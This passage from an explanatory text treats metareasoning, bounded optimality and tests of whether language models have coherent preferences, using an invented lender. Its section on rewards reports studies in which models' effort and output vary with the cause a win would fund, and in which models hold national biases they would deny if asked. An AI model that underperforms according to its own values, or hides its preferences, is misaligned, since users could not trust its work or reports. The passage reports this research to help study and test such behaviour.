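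Here, s is the agent's present state, s′ is its state after the extra thinking, V is how well it can expect to do from a given state, and κ is the penalty for the thinking. E is the average over everything the thinking might reveal.

Suppose the invented lender has an applicant whose risk of default is equally likely to be 5% or 20%. At the average risk of 12.5%, lending has an expected loss of 250, so without further work the program refuses and gets 0. It can instead pay 30 for a more expensive check that shows which risk is correct. Half the time the risk is 5%, and the program lends for an expected gain of 500. Otherwise it refuses. The check therefore raises the expected result from 0 to 250, or to 220 after subtracting its cost.

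If the risk is either 2% or 6%, the same check is worth nothing. The program lends in both cases, so paying 30 for the check couldn't change its decision. A lender should therefore concentrate its checks on files near the cut-off rather than on those whose exact risk is most uncertain.

Even an informative check can be worthless if it isn't reliable enough. The earlier applicant's risk is either 5% or 20%. If the check is right only 60% of the time, a favourable result leaves her average risk at 11%, which is still too high, so the program refuses her whatever the check shows. If the check is right 90% of the time, a favourable result lowers the average to 6.5%, and the check is worth 145 after its cost. The check can change the decision only if it is right more than two-thirds of the time.

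Looking only one step ahead can also undervalue a calculation. Suppose an applicant has two unverified documents, each equally likely to be sound or not. Her risk is 5% if both are sound and 15% otherwise, and verifying each document costs 30. If the first is sound, her average risk is 10%, at which lending gains nothing, so verifying just one document seems not to be worth its cost. But a quarter of the time both are sound, and the lender gains 500. Verifying the second document only if the first is sound costs 45 on average and brings in 125, for a net value of 80.

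Verifying a document brings in new facts, whereas a calculation only works out the consequences of facts the program already has. A perfect reasoner would already know those consequences, so calculating would be worth nothing to it. But a real program can be as unsure about the result of a long simulation as about the contents of a file it hasn't opened, so the value of running the simulation can be worked out in the same way as the value of opening the file. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, an early study of this idea in a high-stakes medical domain, used rough knowledge of how a program's answers improve with time to control how long the program worked before acting.

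### Reasoning about reasoning

Estimating the value of a calculation also takes computation. The estimate was easy for the credit check, which had two possible results. A chess program would have to estimate how each possible line of search might change its choice of move, and Russell and Subramanian observe that this is often harder than choosing the move. The program could first calculate whether the estimate was worth making, but that would take time too, and the same problem would recur without end unless the program at some point followed a rule without evaluating it first.

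Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, measured the benefits and overhead of one such layer of reasoning in AI agents. A controller reviewed progress, listed possible next steps, weighed them against the remaining budget and wrote instructions for the agents doing the work. The controller's calls to a language model came out of the same budget as the work. The comparison system used the same kinds of worker agents but chose each step in a single call. The hardest task was to rebuild a computer program from its documentation and a copy that the agents could run but not read.

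With Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and a budget of 400 calls, agents with the controller passed 56.6% of the tests, compared with 62.7% for agents without it. At 1,200 calls, the agents with the controller did better, passing 67.2% compared with 65.3%. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the score of agents with the controller rose from 64.1% to 71.5% as the budget grew, while the score of agents without it stayed near 64%.

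This is partly because the simpler system often stopped early, using only about 18% of the largest budget with GPT-5.5. But with Opus 4.8 it roughly doubled its calls for a gain of less than three points, so early stopping alone doesn't explain the difference. The controller also kept shorter notes and had a structured memory, and we can't tell from the experiment which of these features helped. A language model judged the controller's options in words instead of calculating their value with a formula, which is one way to end the regress.

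### Choosing the best program

Russell and Subramanian's answer to the regress is to optimise the program before it runs. The designer does the expensive reasoning once, and the program then follows the resulting rule. Of all the programs l that can run on a machine M, a bounded-optimal one has the highest value of:

V(l, M, E)

E is the range of environments the program may face, with their probabilities. V is the average utility of what happens when the program runs in them, including whatever goes wrong while it is still computing. Because the comparison covers only programs that the machine can run, some program always meets the standard. For example, an eight-megabyte computer can hold 2 to the power of about 67 million programs, and at least one of them has the best expected results in tournament chess, but the definition gives no method for finding it.

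Russell and Subramanian found bounded-optimal programs for a simple machine that reads the postcode on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. If the next letter arrives before the machine finishes reading, the machine has to use its best answer so far or reject the letter. It has several reading methods, and the slower ones are more accurate. When the deadline is known, the best program is the single most accurate method that finishes in time. If there is no deadline but each second carries a fixed penalty, the best program is the single method with the highest accuracy after subtracting the penalty for the time it takes.

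When the next letter could arrive at any moment, running several methods in sequence can be better than running one. In another invented example, a quick method takes one second and is right 50% of the time, a slow one takes four seconds and is right 90% of the time, and the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any point in the next ten seconds. The slow method alone finishes in time for 60% of letters, so it sorts 54% correctly. Running the quick method first delays the slow one by a second but gives the program an answer to fall back on, so it sorts 65% correctly. In Russell and Subramanian's simulation, with 40 reading methods and about six letters a minute, the best sequence did about 7% better than the best single method on the same hardware.

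For larger systems, finding the best program is probably unrealistic. "Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents" therefore defines a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, which allows a program to waste a fixed share of the machine's speed. A program meets this standard if, in every sufficiently complex environment, its worst results on a machine some fixed number of times faster would be at least as good as those of any other program on the original machine. A lender could make up for such a program's inefficiency by buying better hardware. But the definition doesn't limit how much faster the machine must be, and a program that needs a millionfold speed-up would be useless in practice.

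This weaker standard also lets a designer plan for unknown deadlines. The designer can take the best program for each deadline in the series one, two, four, eight seconds and so on, then run the programs in turn. On a machine four times as fast, the combination does at least as well as the best program for any particular pattern of deadlines would do on the original machine.

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply bounded optimality to the human mind by looking for the mental shortcut with the highest expected utility after subtracting a penalty for the time and attention it uses. A researcher defines the problem a person faces, proposes which mental operations are available and how much time and attention each takes, derives the best strategy, compares it with what people do, and revises the assumptions if they differ. Taking the first acceptable option can be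 the best strategy when examining each option takes effort, even though it looks careless by the classical standard. Finding the best strategy would itself take time and attention, but Lieder and Griffiths argue that people rarely have to do this on the spot, because evolution and learning have already found a workable strategy for most decisions.

The last step of the method can be abused, because a researcher who revises the assumed time and effort of thinking whenever a prediction fails could make almost any mistake look sensible. Lieder and Griffiths offer the approach as a way of generating testable models, not as a new standard for judging people. The approach is safer to use with machines in one respect, because an engineer can measure a computer's speed and memory instead of inferring them from its errors.

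### When ignoring data improves predictions

Some shortcuts save time and improve accuracy. Tallying counts the reasons for and against an option, giving them all equal weight. A fast-and-frugal tree uses a few yes-or-no questions in order, and at least one answer to each question leads to a decision. A hypothetical lending tree might use only three questions and ignore the rest of the applicant's file. It might refuse anyone who defaulted in the past two years, approve anyone else who has held a job for more than a year, and decide the remaining cases by whether repayments would take up more than 30% of the applicant's income.

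To see how this could help, consider the two sources of error in an estimate:

average squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average estimate is from the truth. Variance is how much the estimate changes from one sample of data to another. Ignoring information usually adds bias but reduces variance.

Suppose 6% of the hypothetical lender's applicants default, but the true rate among self-employed electricians is 8%, and the lender has records for only 50 of them. If the program ignores occupation and uses 6%, it is wrong by two percentage points. If it uses the electricians' own records, its estimate is right on average, but the typical error with 50 records is 3.8 points. In about 21% of such samples, more than five of the 50 default, which puts the estimate above 10%, so the program wrongly refuses every electrician. Using the electricians' own records gives a smaller typical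 error than using 6% only when the lender has more than 184 such records.

If the electricians' true rate were 12%, ignoring occupation would lead the program to lend to all of them and lose an average of 200 on each loan. Extra records would never correct the mistake because the program wouldn't use them.

Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein reported the best-known comparison of such rules in 1999. They used 20 datasets to test how well different methods could tell which of two things scored higher on some measure, such as which of two schools had more dropouts. Each method learned from half the cases and predicted the rest. One method, take-the-best, checks clues from most to least reliable and bases its decision on the first one that separates the two options.

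| Method | Average number of clues used | Correct on cases it learned from | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression, which calculates a separate weight for each clue, fitted the known cases best, but its accuracy fell nine points on new cases, compared with four for the simple rules. The methods differed little on new cases, though, and ordinary regression is a weak benchmark because nothing stops it from giving extreme weights to clues that fit the known cases only by chance.

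Parpart, Jones and Love compared heuristics with a stronger alternative in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (2018). They proved that tallying and take-the-best are limiting cases of Bayesian models whose prior assumptions are so strong that the data can't shift them. Ordinary regression is the opposite extreme, with no such assumptions. In their simulations, models in between did better than either extreme, so giving doubtful information less weight worked better than ignoring it.

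The case for simple rules is therefore strongest when data or computing power is scarce. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, argues that people need good built-in assumptions because they have to learn from one lifetime's experience, while a machine's builders can often collect more data instead. More computation can also replace a shortcut. The fastest human solvers of the Rubik's cube take around 50 moves, using methods that fit in a short booklet, whereas a computer with a very large lookup table never needs more than 20. A lender with data on millions of past loans has little reason to prefer tallying for its accuracy, though it may still value a rule that its staff can read.

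### How long should a language model reason?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and users often have to decide how much reasoning to pay for. *MetaCtrl* (2026) describes overthinking as a failure of metareasoning, in which a model keeps reasoning after the expected benefit no longer justifies it. In lending, computing will seldom be the main cost. If an extra round of reasoning costs 0.05 and approving an applicant at 12% loses 200 on average, the round covers its cost if it prevents one such mistake in 4,000 applications.

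More seriously, extra reasoning may turn right answers into wrong ones. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, report that longer reasoning is often unrelated to correctness and can reduce accuracy. Length alone is a poor guide to whether extra reasoning does harm, because models tend to write more on harder problems. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) finds that, within individual answers, models often reach a correct solution long before they stop, and that some then end with a wrong one. But finding the ideal stopping point this way requires already knowing the right answer, and a lender assessing a new applicant doesn't know it. Huang and colleagues did find that models contain a usable signal of when to stop, although the usual way of generating text obscures it.

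Forcing models to shorten their reasoning can reduce accuracy. On a set of competition mathematics problems, two earlier methods lowered it by 10.0 and 1.3 percentage points. *When2Think* (2026) instead trains a model to adjust how much it reasons to suit the problem. On the same set, the model used 27.9% fewer tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) and its accuracy rose from 46% to 56%. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) taught a small model to begin each answer by choosing no reasoning, brief reasoning or extended reasoning. Its overall accuracy stayed close to the original model's. The brief answers were more accurate than the extended ones only because the model had learned to reserve extended reasoning for harder problems, so the difference does not show that long reasoning does harm.

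In tests of an AI agent, *Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink* (2026) associates excessive reasoning with delays and extra tool use that brought no proportional improvement, and insufficient reasoning with wrong or incomplete answers. A stopping rule has to guard against both, and one result suggests that it could be simple. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) describes work by Hammar and colleagues on models that repeatedly revise their answers. In that work, the threshold for stopping doesn't depend on how many rounds are left, which makes it resemble one of Simon's aspiration levels.

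Dividing effort among several problems seems to be harder for models than working on one. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave seven reasoning models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions. Each exam had a single token budget and showed how many points each question was worth. The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given and almost entirely ignored the points. When the hard questions came first and carried the fewest points, the two strongest models, both versions of DeepSeek-V4, scored 16 to 19 points lower than when the same exams began with the easy ones.

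On the 20-question exams, all seven models would have scored higher, by an average of 5 points, if each question had received an equal share of the budget. The equal-share version also presented the questions separately, so some of its advantage may come from avoiding distraction. On the five-question exams, the models' own allocation was slightly better. Telling the models to plan made them spread their effort more widely but didn't direct it to the more valuable questions.

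A lender that gave one of these models 20 files and a shared reasoning budget could expect the applicants whose files came last to get less attention, whatever the size of their loans. It would do better to submit each file separately and use its own formula to give more reasoning to applicants near the cut-off. To measure what the extra reasoning achieves, it could assign reasoning budgets at random, as *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* proposes. This would separate the effect of longer reasoning from the difficulty of the problem. The lender could use the same trial to check whether the model's choices become more consistent and whether its errors vary more, since average accuracy would not show either.

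### Defending the program and its range of cases

Every method in this section accepts some wrong decisions to save time or to avoid other mistakes. For example, the invented lender might skip its check, which costs 30 per applicant, when its first estimate of an applicant's risk is 5%. Its records show that 5 out of every 1,000 such applicants actually have a risk of 20%, at which a loan loses 1,000 on average. Checking all 1,000 would cost 30,000 and save 5,000, so the lender is right to skip the check.

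One of those five then defaults. A check would have revealed the risk, so the lender can't claim that this loan was the best possible decision. It can only defend the rule, by showing that no feasible alternative would have done better across the applicants it expected. Bounded optimality provides this kind of defence for a program running on a particular machine over a stated range of cases.

The defence of skipping the check fails when the cases change, even if the program's code and answers stay the same. If a recession raises the number of hidden high risks from 5 to 60 in every 1,000, checking everyone would save 60,000 and still cost 30,000. Russell and Subramanian's guarantees for programs that learn assume that the environment stays the same. They call this assumption too restrictive, partly because a learning agent may change the cases it meets.

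The program may be unable to detect the change for itself. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* describes a result by Jhawar and Wang about systems that choose how to adapt to a new setting. If two settings produce the same evidence but call for different actions, any such system can be only so accurate, however well it reasons. For example, applicants' files may look the same just before a large employer closes as they do in a normal year. A program that sees only the files has to treat both years alike, so someone at the lender has to watch the local economy.

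The range of cases is harder to state for an AI agent that works out its own steps. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, suggests judging an agent's decisions by the information, time and resources it had, in line with Simon's bounded rationality. But he points out that an agent may produce a course of action that didn't exist until it received its goal, so engineers can't inspect it before deployment as they can a fixed policy. They have to test the system that generates the policies instead. For a lending agent, the stated range would need to cover the tools it can use, the money it can spend and the actions it can take without approval, as well as the types of applicant and loan. Giving the agent access to a new database would take it outside that range even if the applicants stayed the same.

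If cheaper computation cuts the price of the check from 30 to 4, checking 1,000 applicants costs 4,000 and avoids 5,000 in losses. The lender should then check everyone, and it can no longer use the cost of checking to excuse the five bad loans.

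## Testing whether a trained system has coherent preferences

Someone at the invented lender chose the program's utilities and entered them. If the lender replaces that program with a language model, nobody enters a utility for each outcome, because training shapes the model's answers. The only way to find out whether the model acts as if it had a utility function is to study its choices. In these tests, a model "prefers" one thing to another only in the sense that it chooses it, or chooses it more often.

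Inconsistent choices can cause trouble even when each looks reasonable. Suppose the lender has money for one more loan and asks the model to compare three applicants, two at a time. The model picks Ann over Bob, Bob over Cal, and Cal over Ann. Who gets the loan then depends on which pair the lender starts with. If it starts with Ann and Bob, Ann wins but then loses to Cal, who gets the loan. Starting with Bob and Cal gives the loan to Ann, and starting with Cal and Ann gives it to Bob.

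### A check that needs no correct answers

Testing accuracy requires an answer key, and there is none for questions such as how much profit a lender should give up to approve more first-time buyers. In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), the MIT economist Andrews proposes testing AI systems with representation theorems instead. A representation theorem states that behaviour obeys certain axioms if and only if some objective could have produced it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is an example, but it concerns preferences among all possible lotteries, which no tester could cover. Andrews therefore uses theorems that apply to a finite list of choices. The tester invents some choice problems, records the model's answers and checks them against each other. If the answers pass, no further test of them could show that they violate the axioms.

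De Finetti's theorem on Dutch books provides a test of coherence for probabilities. For preferences, Andrews uses the economist Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem about a buyer with a budget. A buyer who picks one bundle of goods when they could have afforded another reveals that they like the first at least as much. If the other bundle would have cost less, the preference is strict, because the buyer could have had that bundle and something more. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out any chain of these preferences that leads back to its starting point and contains a strict one. Afriat proved that a buyer's choices satisfy GARP if and only if they maximise, within the budget, some utility function that rises with the amount of each good.

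Suppose the invented lender gives its model 10 a day to spend on two kinds of check, payslip checks and phone interviews:

| | Price of a payslip check | Price of an interview | Payslip checks and interviews bought | Cost | Cost of the other day's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 2 | 2 and 4 | 10 | 8 |
| Tuesday | 2 | 1 | 4 and 2 | 10 | 8 |

On Monday the model could have bought Tuesday's bundle for 8 and spent the remaining 2 on another interview. It bought 2 payslip checks and 4 interviews instead, which reveals a strict preference for that bundle over Tuesday's. On Tuesday its choice revealed the opposite preference in the same way, so no single utility function fits both days.

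An efficiency index measures how serious the conflict is. The tester chooses a number e between 0 and 1 and counts a comparison only if the rejected bundle would have cost no more than e times what the buyer spent. At e = 0.9 the limit is 9, so both comparisons count and the conflict remains. At e = 0.8 the limit is 8. Neither rejected bundle is cheaper than that, so neither preference is strict and the conflict disappears. The index is the highest e at which the choices pass the test, which is 0.8 here and 1 for fully consistent choices.

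Andrews notes that the economist Federico Echenique has raised substantive concerns about the usual interpretations of the index, such as reading 0.8 to mean that the buyer wasted a fifth of its budget. The index can also miss a violation. If Tuesday's bundle had cost exactly 10 at Monday's prices, the choices would still break the axiom, but any e below 1 would remove Monday's comparison, so the index would be 1. Andrews proves that randomly drawn prices avoid this problem if the model spends its whole budget and each choice depends only on that day's prices and income.

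A short test is also easy to pass. A system that split its budget at random on these two days would pass about eight times in nine. Andrews makes a similar point about a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues, which used only two goods and relatively few budgets. In that study, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had an average index above 0.997 and outscored people in comparable experiments. Longer tests are much harder to pass, including for people. In the data that *GARP-EFM* (2026) analyses, only 20 of 154 consumers satisfied the axiom across 50 budgets.

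A model could also pass separate tests of its probabilities and its preferences and still fail to combine the two. Suppose it can buy contracts that pay 1 if a local factory closes and contracts that pay 1 if it stays open. On Monday the model has 10 to spend. "Closes" contracts cost 2 each and "stays open" contracts cost 1, and it buys four "closes" and two "stays open". For a cautious or risk-neutral maximiser of expected utility, buying more of the contract that costs twice as much makes sense only if closure is at least twice as likely as survival. On Tuesday the model has 100 to spend and the prices have swapped. It buys 20 "closes" and 40 "stays open", which by the same reasoning makes sense only if survival is at least twice as likely as closure. These purchases satisfy GARP, because the model could not have afforded Tuesday's bundle on Monday. But if it learned nothing overnight,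 no single belief explains both days. Echenique and Kota Saito found the exact condition that rules out such cases, and Andrews knows of no one who has tested a language model against it.

### Fitting utilities to pairwise choices

Most researchers use a simpler method. They describe two outcomes and ask the model which it prefers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues did this in *Utility Engineering* (2025) with 23 models and 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. They presented each pair in both orders, because models often favour whichever option comes first, and recorded how often each model chose each outcome.

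They then looked for utilities that would explain these frequencies. In their statistical model, the utility of each outcome varies from one occasion to the next around an average μ, with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²) )

The function Φ converts the gap between the averages, relative to the variation, into a probability. A relative gap of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 84% and 2 gives 98%. A computer adjusts μ and σ² until the formula matches the observed choices as closely as possible.

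The formula can't fit every pattern of choices. If the average utilities of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, the formula predicts that the model will pick A over B 84% of the time, B over C 84% of the time, and A over C 98% of the time. If the model picked A over C only 60% of the time, no values of μ and σ² would reproduce all three figures. Researchers therefore set some pairs aside, fit the utilities to the rest, and count how often the model chose the outcome with the higher fitted utility in the pairs they set aside.

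Mazeika and colleagues found that the fit improved as models became more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with 25% for a system that tossed a coin for each pair. The value these models placed on a lottery was also closer to the average value of its outcomes. When they answered open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

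Some of the fitted values were disturbing. Those for OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives. When someone directly asks a model with this pattern, its answer may still be that it favours no nationality. A lender with applicants from many countries would want to know about such a ranking.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, reply that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is too easy a test. If a model really prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering*, wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best, and compared every version with the same 30 other statements. A model passed on a given outcome and statement if it chose each better version at least as often as every worse one.

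The average pass rate across 16 model configurations was 59.5%, although the models picked the better of two versions of the same outcome 97% of the time when they compared them directly. They did not apply that ranking consistently when they compared each version with other things.

The pass mark is strict, since a dip from 50% to 48% counts as a failure, and the choices did mostly move in the right direction. But a model that chooses all seven versions equally often also passes, which may have helped the top scorer, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, whose choices hardly changed as the versions improved. The experiment does show that the version on offer can help predict a model's choices even when the model doesn't rank the versions consistently. For one model that had only been through the first stage of training, knowing the version helped to predict its choices for 99% of the outcomes, but it passed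 the ranking test only 10.1% of the time.

Ajayi and colleagues also dispute that coherence grows with scale. Without written reasoning, the three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed 25.3%, 54.1% and 41.3% of the time, from smallest to largest. But three sizes of one model are weak evidence against a trend across 23 models, especially since developers often train small models on the output of large ones. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) support the earlier finding in *AI Revealed Preferences*. They had 20 models carry out the tasks the models chose, and report that both the coherence and the strength of preferences increased with capability.

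### How the question changes the result

Letting a model reason in writing usually makes it more consistent. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested several families of models on von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. Models that wrote out their reasoning satisfied the axioms more often, while those that answered immediately often failed. In the study by Ajayi and colleagues, reasoning raised the pass rates of the three GPT-5.4 models by 17 to 33 percentage points but lowered GLM-4.5's.

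Tak and colleagues conclude that there is no sound basis for using models without reasoning for economic decisions. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, give a reason to soften that conclusion. They had 12 models choose between investments with stated average returns and risks, answering with a single letter and no reasoning. Every model favoured an investment with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse on both. When a model preferred investment A to B and B to C, it also preferred A to C in at least 95% of cases for 11 of the models and in 86% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. But choosing between two pairs of numbers is a narrow task, so both studies can be right.

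The same models did badly when something irrelevant changed. When offered two identical investments, most strongly favoured one of the labels. Adding a third investment that was worse than both also changed the odds between the original two. (The independence axiom is a different requirement, which concerns lotteries with a shared part.) On a scale where 1 means no change, the scores ranged from 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B. A score of 0.122 means the odds changed roughly fifteenfold, enough to turn an even choice into a 94% to 6% split. Buchanan and Foster point out that such shifts rarely reverse a clear preference and matter mainly when two options are close. For a lender, they would matter mainly for applicants near the cut-off.

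The high consistency scores also come after a correction. Buchanan and Foster showed each pair twice, with the labels swapped, and removed the part of the model's preference that depended on the label. Suppose a model's internal scores favour option A by 3 when A is the safer investment and by 1 when A is the riskier one. Half the difference between 3 and 1 is 1, so the corrected result is a preference of 1 for the safer investment. But A had the higher score both times, so the model would most likely have picked A whichever investment it was. A user who doesn't make the same correction gets the uncorrected choice.

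Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) show in *Do large language models rank moral values?* how much such corrections can hide. They gave five models pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which act was worse. Each act violated one of seven values, such as loyalty, fairness or care for people's physical safety. Six levels of severity and two orders of presentation gave 12 sets of 21 comparisons for each model, or 60 sets in all.

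In 36 of the 60 sets, the model gave at least a 50% probability to every choice required by a single ranking of the seven values. Tossing a coin for each comparison would produce a ranking in about one set in 400, so the models' choices had some structure. But 50% is a weak threshold, and only 8 sets still fitted a single ranking when it was raised to 90%. Wasson and colleagues also tested whether a model might be switching between several rankings, and 13 sets fitted that description.

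Reversing the order of presentation changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 cases. In one of these cases, the model Grok ranked harm to people's physical safety as the worst violation in the original order but as the second least bad in the reversed order.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a stable ranking, and the four rankings were nearly the same. But for at least three of the models, the average ranking matched none of the individual sets. A version of the lending example shows how this can happen:

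| Probability of choosing | Original order | Reversed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann over Bob | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Bob over Cal | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Ann over Cal | 40% | 90% | 65% |

In the original order, the model's preferences form a cycle from Ann to Bob to Cal and back to Ann. In the reversed order, the cycle runs the other way. Averaging the two gives a consistent ranking with Ann first and Cal last, but the model's answers don't follow that ranking in either order. The lender could produce the ranking in practice by asking every question in both orders and combining the answers, but the consistency would then come from the lender's procedure.

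The same caution applies to *Utility Engineering*, which also averaged over the two orders in which the outcomes were presented. If a model always picks whichever outcome comes first, averaging makes it look indifferent between them.

A model's choices can also depend on the role it is given and how a problem is worded. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which roles such as "biotechnology expert" made choices much less consistent with the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). He recommends giving the model one role for each batch of questions, since there is no reason why a model playing a weather forecaster should agree with the same model playing an investor. But he would count it as a violation if rewording a problem changed the model's answer.

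It is not always clear whether a change to a prompt alters only the wording or the problem itself. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), the average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium version of a product when the prompt suggested pleasure as when it suggested practical use. Describing the purchase as a special treat had the largest effect, and a shopper might reasonably want something better for a treat. The smaller effect of paying with a gift card instead of from a bank account is harder to defend, though people do something similar.

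A prompt can change a model's preferences while leaving them fairly coherent. Tak and colleagues offered a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, a choice between a sure sum and a gamble. Normally it took whichever was worth more on average. When the prompt told it to act afraid, it almost never gambled, and when the prompt told it to act angry, it sometimes gambled even though the sure sum was worth more. Yet emotional prompts lowered its scores on the four axioms only modestly. A tester who used a single prompt would find reasonably consistent preferences but wouldn't learn that another prompt would reveal different ones.

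### Do models work harder for what they prefer?

Many people worry about a preference ranking such as GPT-4o's because they expect it to influence what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models do better work when offered a reward they prefer, which is one form of that influence.

Zhou and Ackerman first fitted utilities for seven models in four areas: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving different animals, and enacting political policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices they had set aside, and at least 88.9% for every model in every area, so the preferences were coherent by the usual standard.

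Each model then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models judged each pair of entries without knowing which reward each entry had been written for.

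Excluding ties, the entries written for preferred rewards won 51.2% of the time, and the margin of error included 50%. More than half of the 8,400 comparisons were ties. The preferred reward did not reliably improve the result in any of the 28 combinations of seven models and four kinds of work.

That could have meant that the judges couldn't recognise better work, or that the models couldn't produce it on demand. Zhou and Ackerman therefore ran the same competition again, but kept the reward constant and changed a different part of the prompt.

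| Difference between the two prompts | Win rate of the first version | Combinations with a reliable improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred reward or less preferred reward | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| Plain request for maximum effort or no request | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |

The models could evidently do better work, and the judges could see it. The models also responded to some rewards. When winning would fund something harmful, their entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no stated reward. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so this result may reflect that training rather than the models' fitted preferences.

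The researchers also looked for other explanations of why preferred rewards did not improve the essays. Larger differences in utility did not produce larger differences in essay quality. The models were capable of better work, since asking them for effort improved on the same baseline that preferred rewards failed to beat. Allowing them to reason before writing made no difference. A model may still treat the sponsor's promise as fiction, in which case the result would be weak evidence about rewards that the model had reason to think were real.

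Zhou and Ackerman conclude that fitted preferences of this kind do not act as incentives, and that worrying ones are therefore not necessarily a safety concern. The first conclusion fits their evidence well, at least for the models they tested, which did not include the most advanced. The second needs more care, because in many jobs the output is itself a choice. A lending model that compares two applicants does much the same thing as a model that compares two outcomes in a preference test. A bias by nationality could affect which applicant it picks, even if the model would never write a better essay to get an outcome the bias favors.

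Other studies suggest that the gap between preferences and behaviour is only partial. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and what they refused to do, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. In *Value Leakage* (2026), models' persistence at a task that led to a donation depended on who would receive the money. Persistence is a measure of effort, so this result is in some tension with the finding on written work. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers used models' answers to direct questions to predict the final round of several economic games, where there were no later rounds to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the models themselves would end up with.

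A lender should therefore test the model's preferences on the kind of decision the model will make. If the lender wants more careful work, it should ask for that plainly instead of promising the model a reward.

### What a pass or a fail shows

If a model passes a coherence test, at least one utility function fits the choices it made under the role and wording the tester used. That function may still be a bad one, so Andrews offers his measures only as a supplement to other checks. He also suggests using them in training to penalize inconsistency.

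Passing a consistency test also doesn't show that a system's utility function is the lender's. All 12 models that Buchanan and Foster studied were averse to risk, but the most cautious was nearly four times as averse as the least. By their estimates, Ministral 3 8B would favour an investment with an average return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20% over one with an average return of 12% and a standard deviation of 35%, while Qwen3 8B would favour the second. Replacing one model with the other would therefore change what a client owned, even if both passed every consistency test.

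A developer can change such preferences. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to adopt either of two attitudes to risk, and its later choices matched the targets closely. Mazeika and colleagues trained a version of the same model to follow the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly from 73.2% to 90.6%. A lender that finds consistent preferences it dislikes may therefore be able to correct them once it has decided what they should be.

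A failed test shows that no single utility function over the outcomes, as the tester described them, produced all the choices. It doesn't identify which choice was wrong, or show that any of them did harm. For example, if Ann, Bob and Cal are equally good risks, the lender's expected profit is the same whoever gets the loan. A failure may also come from the test's format, because a test that forces a choice can't record that two options are impossible to rank. *Utility Engineering* instead uses "completeness" to mean how decisively a model chooses, and Buchanan and Foster use it to mean how reliably a model answers with one of the permitted letters.

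The cause of a failure therefore matters more than the score. If a model ranks loyalty above fairness for serious wrongs and below it for minor ones, the difference in severity may justify the change, but nothing justifies a change caused by swapping the order of the options. If a lender's model ranks Ann above Bob but reverses the ranking when their files are swapped, the lender can't defend choosing Ann by saying that the model gave more weight to her income than to his savings.

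Results also go out of date. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the findings of such tests as sensitive to the prompt, model, version and subject. A published score for a model's moral or investment choices is therefore weak evidence of how it will treat loan applications. A lender can run its own test on copies of real files, with the same prompt and amount of reasoning it will use in practice. It could present each pair of applicants in both orders, or write seven versions of one file that differ only in income and check that a higher income never lowers the chance of approval.

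## Predicting behaviour in new circumstances

A lender can test its model on copies of real files, but the model will eventually be used in a situation unlike any of them, such as a recession or a new kind of loan. If the model is rational, anyone who knows its goals and beliefs can predict its choice by working out which option best serves those goals, given those beliefs. But tests only show what the model did, and very different goals and beliefs can produce the same actions.

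### Different beliefs and goals behind the same decisions

Suppose the invented lender is comparing two programs. Program A estimates each applicant's risk of default correctly and counts a default as a loss of 9,000. Program B halves every risk and counts a default as a loss of 19,000. If an applicant's true risk is p, the programs calculate these values for lending:

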